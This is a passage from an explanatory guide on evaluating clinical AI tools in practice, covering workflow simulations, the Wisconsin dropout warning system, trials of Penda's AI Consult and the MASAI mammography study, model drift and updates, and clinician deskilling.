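Model A has a much higher AUC because it ranks all ten ill patients in the top 20. But if the clinic can see only five patients, it will reach two ill patients with model A and five with model B. If it can see 20, it will reach ten with A and six with B. The better choice depends on how many patients the clinic can see, so a buyer should ask for the precision at the number of cases its own staff can handle.

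A team can also have enough capacity on average but too little on busy days. If it can follow up three patients a day, and the model flags six on Monday and none on Tuesday, three of Monday's patients may go home before anyone reaches them.

### Simulating the workflow

When several limits apply at once, a simulation is easier to use than a formula. Jung and colleagues used data from 178 real admissions to Stanford's general medicine service. Each admission's data included the model's score, the length of stay and an experienced palliative care nurse's judgement of whether the patient might die within a year. The model's AUC against the nurse's judgement was 0.86.

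The computer then simulated 5,000 days. For each day, it drew a realistic number of new patients, 9.4 on average, and picked that many at random from the 178. It compared their scores with a threshold to decide whom to flag, then added up the costs. In the best case, every suitable patient whom the model flagged had the conversation. The researchers then added obstacles and measured how much of the best-case saving remained.

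| Obstacle | Share of the best-case benefit left |
|---|---|
| Staff can hold one conversation a day | Just under 50% |
| 30% of suitable patients cannot take part for non-clinical reasons, such as having declined before | Just under 75% |
| A conversation takes two days to complete, on average | About 75% |
| A conversation takes four days to complete, on average | 62.5% |
| Three conversations a day, 10% cannot take part, two days to complete | About 65% |
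| The same, but an outpatient clinic reaches half of those missed through lack of time or early discharge | 76% |

Every row uses the same model. Delay matters so much because 57% of patients stayed in hospital for three days or less, so many went home before staff could arrange the conversation with their families. The benefit of raising the daily limit soon levelled off because there were few days when four or more patients needed a conversation.

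The simulation also showed that, at every starting capacity, an outpatient clinic that reached half of the missed patients produced a larger gain than one extra hospital conversation a day. A hospital could learn this before hiring anyone, but would not have learned it from a more accurate model.

The capacity figures are probably too optimistic. The researchers applied the daily limit only to correctly flagged patients, but in a real hospital, staff with three places a day would use some of them on false alarms, patients who did not need the conversation. The results also depend on one nurse's judgement of a small group of patients.

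*APLUS* (Wornow, Gyang Ross and colleagues, 2023) turned this approach into a reusable software library. A team describes its workflow as a series of steps with limited staff or appointments, and the software sends simulated patients through it one by one. APLUS ML's *Tutorial (PAD)* applies it to three models that look for narrowed arteries outside the heart, with AUCs of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.81. The team can check whether the most accurate model is still worth more than the others when patients compete for the same appointments. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a study protocol for a model that looks for an inherited connective tissue disorder, calls for such a simulation before significant resources are committed to using the model.

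A simulation needs accurate figures for delays, refusals and capacity, but few studies collect them. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, examined 275 publications on AI in health care and found workflow or process measures in only 13. A team may therefore have to time its own steps first. It should also rerun the simulation with higher and lower values to see whether the decision depends on a guess.

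### Predicting school dropout in Wisconsin

The same problems arise outside medicine. In 2012 the US state of Wisconsin introduced the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated how likely each pupil in grades 5 to 8 was to finish high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about the pupil and the school, and labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk. School staff could look up the results on a website, and counsellors mainly used them to decide which new high school pupils to help first.

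*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions with the outcomes of about 215,000 pupils. The AUC was 0.80. Nearly 97% of the pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, while fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk did.

To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These pupils are almost identical on average, so a jump in graduation at the cut-off is probably due to the label. Pupils just inside the high-risk group were about 5 percentage points more likely to graduate, but the interval ran from −2 to 12, so the label may have had no effect. A real gain of 5 points would be substantial for those pupils, roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one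 at the 85th. But only about 11% of pupils received the high-risk label, so even if all of them gained 5 points, the state's graduation rate of about 90% would rise by only about half a point.

One possible reason for the weak result is that schools had too little money and guidance to give effective help to the pupils labelled high-risk. The state recommended that schools start with these pupils but did not require it, and about a third of school districts did not regularly log in. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether pupils received help that failed or no help. Perdomo and colleagues limited their estimate to districts that logged in at least once a year, so unread scores do not fully explain the weak result.

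The state may also have learned little from the scores that it did not already know. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and average test scores. Of the 11% of pupils each model ranked as most at risk, 61% of the full model's group graduated, compared with 68% of the simpler model's group. Both groups clearly needed help. If help raises the chance of graduating by the same 5 percentage points for any pupil who is not already almost certain to graduate, helping either group would produce the same number of extra graduates, even though the full model is more accurate.

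That conclusion depends on the help working equally well for both groups. Individual tutoring might do more for a pupil who is failing than for an average pupil at a struggling school. The simpler model also gives everyone in the same school environment the same score, so it misses pupils who are struggling at good schools. But it suits measures that help a whole school, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it offers a "much more actionable" way to improve graduation rates. The finding may not apply elsewhere, since it depends on how sharply Wisconsin's school districts are divided by income and race.

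The AUC also does not show whether the ranking was fair. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils scored about 0.35 and other pupils about 0.6, where a lower score means a higher predicted risk. A counsellor who started with the highest predicted risk and had time for only a few pupils would have reached the White pupils first, even though both groups needed help equally.

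## Controlled trials of a workflow with and without the model

The Wisconsin researchers had no randomly chosen group of schools without the scores, so they compared pupils on either side of a cut-off. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign some people to work with the model and others to work without it, so the two groups should be alike in everything else, such as the data feed, the skill of the staff and the number of free appointments. If the results then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is the model's contribution to that workflow.

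### What to randomise

Researchers can randomise patients, clinicians, periods of time or whole sites.

| Unit | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | In a Swedish breast screening trial, software assigned each woman's examination to a group | The same staff work in both groups and may carry over what they learn from the model |
| Clinician | In a Kenyan trial of AI Consult, each clinician worked either with the tool or without it | Colleagues share advice, and one clinician's patients tend to get similar care |
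| Period | The LungIMPACT researchers switched priority on or off for each weekday at each site | Work left over from one day affects the next |
| Site | A hospital group could give the X-ray program to half of its hospitals | Hospitals differ widely, and a trial can usually include only a few |

*Contamination* occurs when the comparison group gets some of the model's benefit. Suppose a tool cuts errors from 30% of visits to 20%, and clinicians without it pick up a quarter of that improvement from colleagues who have it. Their error rate falls to 27.5%, so the trial measures a gain of 7.5 points instead of 10. Detecting the smaller gain takes about 73% more patients, according to the sample-size formula below.

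Randomising whole clinics would prevent most contamination, but it has a cost of its own. Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. The trial has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here m is the number of patients per clinician or clinic, and ρ measures how alike those patients' results are, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.0056, the design effect is 1.5 for 90 patients per clinician and more than 4 for 600 patients per clinic.

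The rarity of the outcome matters even more. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients with the outcome in the two groups. The table applies the formula to rates close to those in the Kenyan clinics. The totals cover both groups and leave out the design effect.

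| Change to detect | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors fall from 34.5% to 29% of visits | 2,200 |
| Treatment failures fall from 2% to 1% | 4,600 |
| Treatment failures fall from 2% to 1.5% | 21,600 |
| Hospitalisations and deaths fall from 0.4% to 0.3% | 109,000 |

Diagnostic errors are a *process measure*, which describes how clinicians did their work, while treatment failures and deaths are *outcome measures*, which describe what happened to patients. A trial can easily be large enough to detect a difference in diagnostic errors but far too small to detect one in treatment failures or deaths.

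### How AI Consult works

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult into its electronic patient record to check clinicians' work during visits. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a supervised internship and treats every kind of illness. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed the tool.

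The first version, from February 2024, ran only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically whenever the clinician fills in a key field, such as the notes, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on. The software sends GPT-4o the record so far, along with instructions that summarise local guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the problem as it is.

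Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. A check that runs too early is no use either, because it flags information as missing when the clinician hasn't typed it yet.

An early check of this kind caused the loop of alerts mentioned in the section on integration testing. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was halfway through the notes, the software treated the click to acknowledge it as leaving the notes. It then checked the half-written notes, which could produce another red alert and restart the process. Engineers stopped the loop by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a check.

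Penda set the thresholds for each colour by writing definitions and examples into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs produced a red alert, because a clinician can hardly choose tests without them. At first, gaps in the patient's history also produced a red alert, but this led to so many alerts that Penda relaxed the rule, even though the model's criticisms were reasonable. Penda added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen had waited in case an alert was coming.

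The tool's responses became slow only in live use, because many clinicians were using it at once. Staff discovered this by watching clinicians at work, and engineers brought the average response time below three seconds. Speed was also why Penda used GPT-4o instead of a slower reasoning model that might have handled difficult cases better.

### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran hidden in the background, as in a silent trial, so Penda could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

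In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red problem unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then worked to increase use of the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and clinical leaders discussed cases in which a red alert had improved care. Each clinician with the tool also learned how often they left red problems unresolved compared with their peers. Some had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. The share of visits with an unresolved red problem fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

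The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the written records of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and o3, also graded the records.

| Reduction in errors | First month, physicians' grades | Main period, physicians' grades | Main period, GPT-4.1 | Main period, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
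| History | 17% | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 22% | 19% |

In the main period, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The first-month figures for diagnosis and treatment are compatible with no effect. The clinics used GPT-4o throughout, so the later gains probably came from the uptake work, faster responses and better instructions to the model. However, the intervals for the two periods overlap.

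The AI graders mostly found larger gains than the physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because one language model was grading notes that clinicians had revised to satisfy another. The AI graders agreed with individual physicians at least as well as physicians agreed with each other, but agreement on single visits does not rule out a bias in favour of one group.

The physicians' grades have a similar weakness because they are also based on notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked the right questions but did not write down the answers would have appeared to make an error. The 32% fall in history errors could therefore partly reflect a change in what clinicians wrote rather than in what they did.

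Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, another reason to want an independent trial.

### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested the same tool at all 16 clinics. The trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Treatment failure meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed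 diagnosis or death. A panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which cases met this definition.

The panel also graded the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better grade were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Measures of what clinicians did for particular conditions and how patients fared did not clearly improve.

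| Measure | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct antibiotic decision for patients with fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Malnourished children diagnosed, of those assessed | 38% | 36% | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
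| Hospitalisation or death | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, more than the $0.04 that GPT-4o cost per patient. The $0.04 excludes the cost of building and supporting the software.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Given the interval, a fall that large is unlikely, but a smaller benefit is still possible. Co-author Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients would have recovered anyway, so better decisions may change few outcomes.

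Contamination of the comparison group may also have hidden some of the tool's benefit. A configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in that group access to the tool. Clinicians in both groups also worked in the same buildings, and one clinician in the 2025 study had noticed that better notes were having "a ripple effect on non users of AI". The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, at almost the same clinics, so some clinicians in its comparison group had probably just spent eleven weeks with the tool. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which any field's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they were learning to avoid mistakes before an alert appeared. If they kept those habits, the comparison group would have performed better than clinicians who had never used the tool.

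### Why the crude and adjusted figures disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool and 94 of 4,654 without it. The crude odds ratio is about 1.08, which slightly favours working without the tool, while the adjusted ratio of 0.77 favours the tool. Both can be correct because the adjusted ratio accounts for which clinic and clinician each patient visited.

This invented example with two clinics shows how the direction can reverse:

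| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 in 1,000 (1.0%) | 42 in 3,000 (1.4%) |
| Total | 100 in 4,000 (2.5%) | 82 in 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of the patients in its group come from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

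The real groups were also unevenly spread across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the comparison group, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but this imbalance is a likely cause. Another possible cause is that a few clinicians in the AI group had unusually many failures, which would count for less in the adjusted analysis. In the 2025 study, Penda avoided much of this kind of imbalance by splitting the clinicians within each clinic between the two groups.

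The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is easy to misread. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The AI group actually had eight more failures. The 23% is a statistical model's estimate of the decrease had the clinics and clinicians been comparable. Its interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, or from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

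The estimates also favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it would be if each clinic had been estimated separately. The method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them, so the estimate for a clinic with few failures will usually favour the tool if the average does.

### What clinicians did with the alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice safe and appropriate in 918, unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42, and neutral in 40. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response justified in only 284 cases.

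Partial compliance was a bigger problem than refusal. At least 289 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who followed only part of the advice, since full acceptances and refusals together totaled only 427. For example, a clinician might stop an unnecessary antibiotic but not order the test that the model also recommended.

A newer model than GPT-4o would probably give better advice, but the advice in the red alerts was already appropriate in 92% of cases, so most of the room for improvement there is in how clinicians respond. A newer model could help more by noticing problems that GPT-4o missed, but a review of alerts cannot measure that benefit. The trial offered clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool, and the first month of the 2025 study suggests that the tool may achieve little without active support.

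### A successful trial in breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether a program could decide which examinations need two readers and help radiologists find cancers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial.

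Transpara, the program that the New York hospital checked on its own stored cases, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7% scored 10. For scores of 8 or higher, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the images themselves. The program flagged roughly the top 1% separately, and the radiologists were to call those women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without the program.

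Software randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. The same 16 radiologists read examinations from both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read. The program failed to analyse 342 examinations, which then received the standard two readings.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

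| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those women | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met that aim.

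Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes the ratio as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. That figure needs the same caution as the 23% from Kenya, because its confidence interval includes zero reduction. Unlike the Kenya study, MASAI did not need a reduction to succeed, because radiologists are scarce and finding as many cancers with much less reading would already have been useful.

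The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because many of the extra cancers detected with AI would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Sensitivity is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without it, which gives sensitivities of 338/420 and 262/355. Radiologists detected 76 more cancers with AI, but only about 11 fewer appeared later.

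Finding such a cancer early can save a woman's life, or it can lead to treatment for a tumour that would never have harmed her, which is called overdiagnosis. Both outcomes count as successes when sensitivity is calculated. Reassuringly, the AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, and its interval cancers included fewer large ones (38 against 48). But the biggest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive (100 against 67). Only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women develop advanced cancer or die of it. The trial used one program, one make of scanner and a Swedish screening service that calls back few women, so the results may differ elsewhere.

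The radiologists seem to have needed time to get used to the program. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that detection was about 20% higher with AI in the interim results for the first 80,033 women, a difference that was not yet statistically significant. Across the whole trial, detection was 29% higher. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to use the program better and came to trust it more, although chance could also explain the change.

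### Older computer-aided detection

Radiologists had tried software for reading mammograms before, with much less success. In 1998 the FDA first approved computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. By 2002 the US public insurance programme Medicare paid for it, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of US mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

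Tests outside the clinic had shown that CAD could help. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that doctors had considered normal, 31 of them from women who later developed an interval cancer. With CAD, the radiologists identified cancer in 42% of their readings of those 31 mammograms, up from 32% without it. But they also wanted to call back 24% of the healthy women, up from 17%. The software put an average of 2.8 marks on each case. At that rate, a radiologist screening 1,000 women would have to check about 2,800 marks to find perhaps five or six cancers.

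Three observational studies found no clear benefit from CAD in ordinary practice. Fenton and colleagues compared US screening centres with and without CAD between 1998 and 2002, and found that radiologists were less accurate overall when they used it. A study published in 2011 found more callbacks and no gain in sensitivity. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms and again found no improvement in accuracy. By then, most American women had been screened with CAD for years. Differences between centres or radiologists could have influenced the results of all three studies.

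MASAI turned out differently partly because its software was better. A modern program can rank examinations by risk well enough for radiologists to concentrate on a small group, which is impossible when a program marks most normal mammograms. The program was also used differently. American radiologists had to check CAD's marks on top of their usual reading. In MASAI, the score determined how many people read each examination, and a radiologist who knew that a woman's risk was low had less reason to call her back.

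The human readers kept false alarms down by calling back only 39% of the women whom the program had placed in the highest-risk group. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies that used AI in place of one of the two readers, or to send cases to a consensus meeting. Those studies found 4% to 5% more cancers, compared with 29% in MASAI. They used different programs, so the workflow may explain only part of the gap.

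Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, had already reviewed the evidence on whether one radiologist with CAD was at least as accurate as two radiologists. A randomised trial before CAD came into general use could have answered that question much earlier.

### When a process measure can stand in for an outcome

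Both the AI Consult and MASAI studies found improvement in a process measure. The extra cancers found at screening in MASAI are a better sign of benefit to patients than the better grades for clinical notes in AI Consult.

Screening centres already have a route to treatment: the woman returns for a biopsy, and if it confirms cancer, surgeons and oncologists treat her. Earlier studies have shown that mammography screening reduces deaths from breast cancer. The AI group in MASAI had only 83 more callbacks among 53,000 women, so investigating the extra cancers did not overload the clinics. In LungIMPACT, by contrast, reports arrived sooner but the rest of the pathway stayed the same.

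A note can improve without any change in care. AI Consult let clinicians copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record, so a clinician could write down an excellent plan and still treat the patient as before. The measures of antibiotic use and blood pressure treatment are harder to improve by copying text, and they did not improve. But they cover few patients, so they do not prove that care stayed the same.

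A team can also estimate how much a change in process should change outcomes. If treatment errors caused every treatment failure, and each error were equally likely to cause one, the 13% fall in treatment errors in the 2025 study would reduce failures from 2% to 1.74%. Detecting that reduction would take about 85,000 patients, before allowing for the design effect. If errors caused only a quarter of failures, it would take about 1.4 million. On these assumptions, the 2026 trial had little chance of detecting a benefit of this size. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

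When a trial of that size is impossible, a process measure may be the best evidence available. Such a measure is most convincing if earlier trials have linked it to the outcome, if people cannot improve it just by writing more, and if the researchers also measure likely harms such as false alarms and longer visits. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so it remains uncertain how much time, if any, AI Consult adds to a visit.

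Outcome measures can also mislead, particularly those that depend on what patients notice. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted. A short follow-up can also miss a benefit. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that an alert about a baby's fast heart rate led her to find a congenital heart defect in a child she would otherwise have sent home with a cold. If she had, and the cold had cleared up without anyone finding the defect within 14 days, the trial would have counted the visit as a success.

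## What changes after deployment

A trial measures a workflow as it is during the trial. MASAI, for example, compared two ways of reading mammograms in Sweden in 2021 and 2022. A screening centre that adopts the same program today may have newer scanners, an updated model and radiologists who have worked with AI since their training. Its results can drift from the trial's even if nobody there decides to change anything.

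### New data

*Drift* is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to the right answer. New scanners were one of the changes that shifted the scores of Google's breast screening software in London. A flu season changes how many patients are ill, which changes the positive predictive value. The meaning of an input can also change. Suppose doctors order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, and the hospital then starts running the test on every new patient. The order looks the same in the record but no longer means that a doctor suspects sepsis, so a model that treats it as a sign of sepsis will overestimate the risk for many patients.

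Users' requests change too. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a language model assistant that Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built into its patient record. It summarises and finds facts in a patient's documents, searches medical literature and drafts notes. In a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians, 25% of conversations were about differential diagnosis (the possible causes of a patient's symptoms) and 15% were about note writing. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people used it between May and October 2025. Clinical decision support, the nearest category to diagnosis, made up 11% of their conversations, and note writing made up 21%. A test set based on the pilot would have given diagnosis about twice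 the weight it had in routine use.

### New versions of the model

An update that makes a model more accurate can make the people who use it less accurate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have scars on their lungs. A chest X-ray program is wrong about half of these patients and right about everyone else, so its accuracy is 90%. Radiologists who have learned this judge the patients with scars themselves, with 80% accuracy, and accept the program's answer for the rest. Together they are right in 160 + 800 = 960 cases, or 96%.

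A new version of the program is wrong about only 20 patients with scars, but also about 40 without them. Its accuracy rises to 94%. Radiologists who keep their old habit are now right in 160 + 760 = 920 cases, or 92%. If they switch to accepting every answer, they reach 94%, which is still worse than before, because they can no longer tell which patients the program is likely to get wrong.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, if the old version also made all 20 of the new version's errors on scarred lungs, compatibility is 860 out of 900, or about 96%. They found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three prediction tasks, and they proposed penalising new errors during training, which somewhat reduces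 accuracy. A hospital that replays stored cases before an update can also tell its radiologists where the new errors are.

Users can adjust only to changes they know about, and the supplier of a hosted model can change its servers or settings without changing the model's name. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. One fault initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for longer inputs. After a routine change in how the servers shared their load, that share reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

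A customer can rerun a fixed set of its own cases every day, but a small set reveals only large changes. If a model passes 90% of 100 cases, its daily score can vary by chance with a standard deviation of up to 3 points, which would hide a fault that spoils 1% of answers.

The Brussels hospital runs its model on its own server, so it decides when the model changes. Staff first test a new model on medical exam questions and on the hospital's own tasks. A group of physicians then tries it in real clinical work for a set period, and the hospital releases or rejects it based on their feedback. The hospital also keeps a record of versions so staff can trace each answer to the version that produced it.

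### Working without the model

People who work with a model can learn from it, as clinicians using AI Consult apparently did when their red alerts became less frequent. They may also get worse at working without it, which matters if a software fault or cyber-attack makes it unavailable. The main evidence for this loss of skill, called *deskilling*, comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

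*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the software only on some days, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

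The workload and the patients changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also questions whether doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

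The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. She also notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost the same in both periods.

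After the AI software was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before its introduction. A change in the patients or the workload would easily explain this drop, since randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about 8 points. But Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors' own detection had declined and the AI only partly made up for it. If so, a trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI can exaggerate the benefit. In Poland, such a trial would have found a gain of 2.9 points, even though detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than before the software was introduced.

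A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
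| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The odds ratio for the period after AI compared with the period before was 1.03 for the less experienced doctors (interval 0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 for the experienced ones (0.76 to 1.12). The interval for experienced doctors excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one, and the two studies counted different growths. The result for less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Their last phase came about 17 months after their first, on average, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that last phase.

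In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may also have moved their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They recommend recording performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular periods of work with the AI switched off. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating. The evidence for deskilling is still weak, since *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of it in clinical work only in the Polish study. But a hospital that already tracks detection rates could keep separate records for work with and without AI with little extra work.

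### Predictions that change the outcome

When doctors act on a prediction, they can make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live for at least six months. The model bases its predictions on how fast the tumour grows, because patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner. However, fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit.

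These invented figures show the result for 100 patients with each kind of tumour. The model predicts survival for slow-growing tumours and death for fast-growing ones.

| | Before: everyone treated | With the model: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| Correct predictions | 60% | 70% |
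| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

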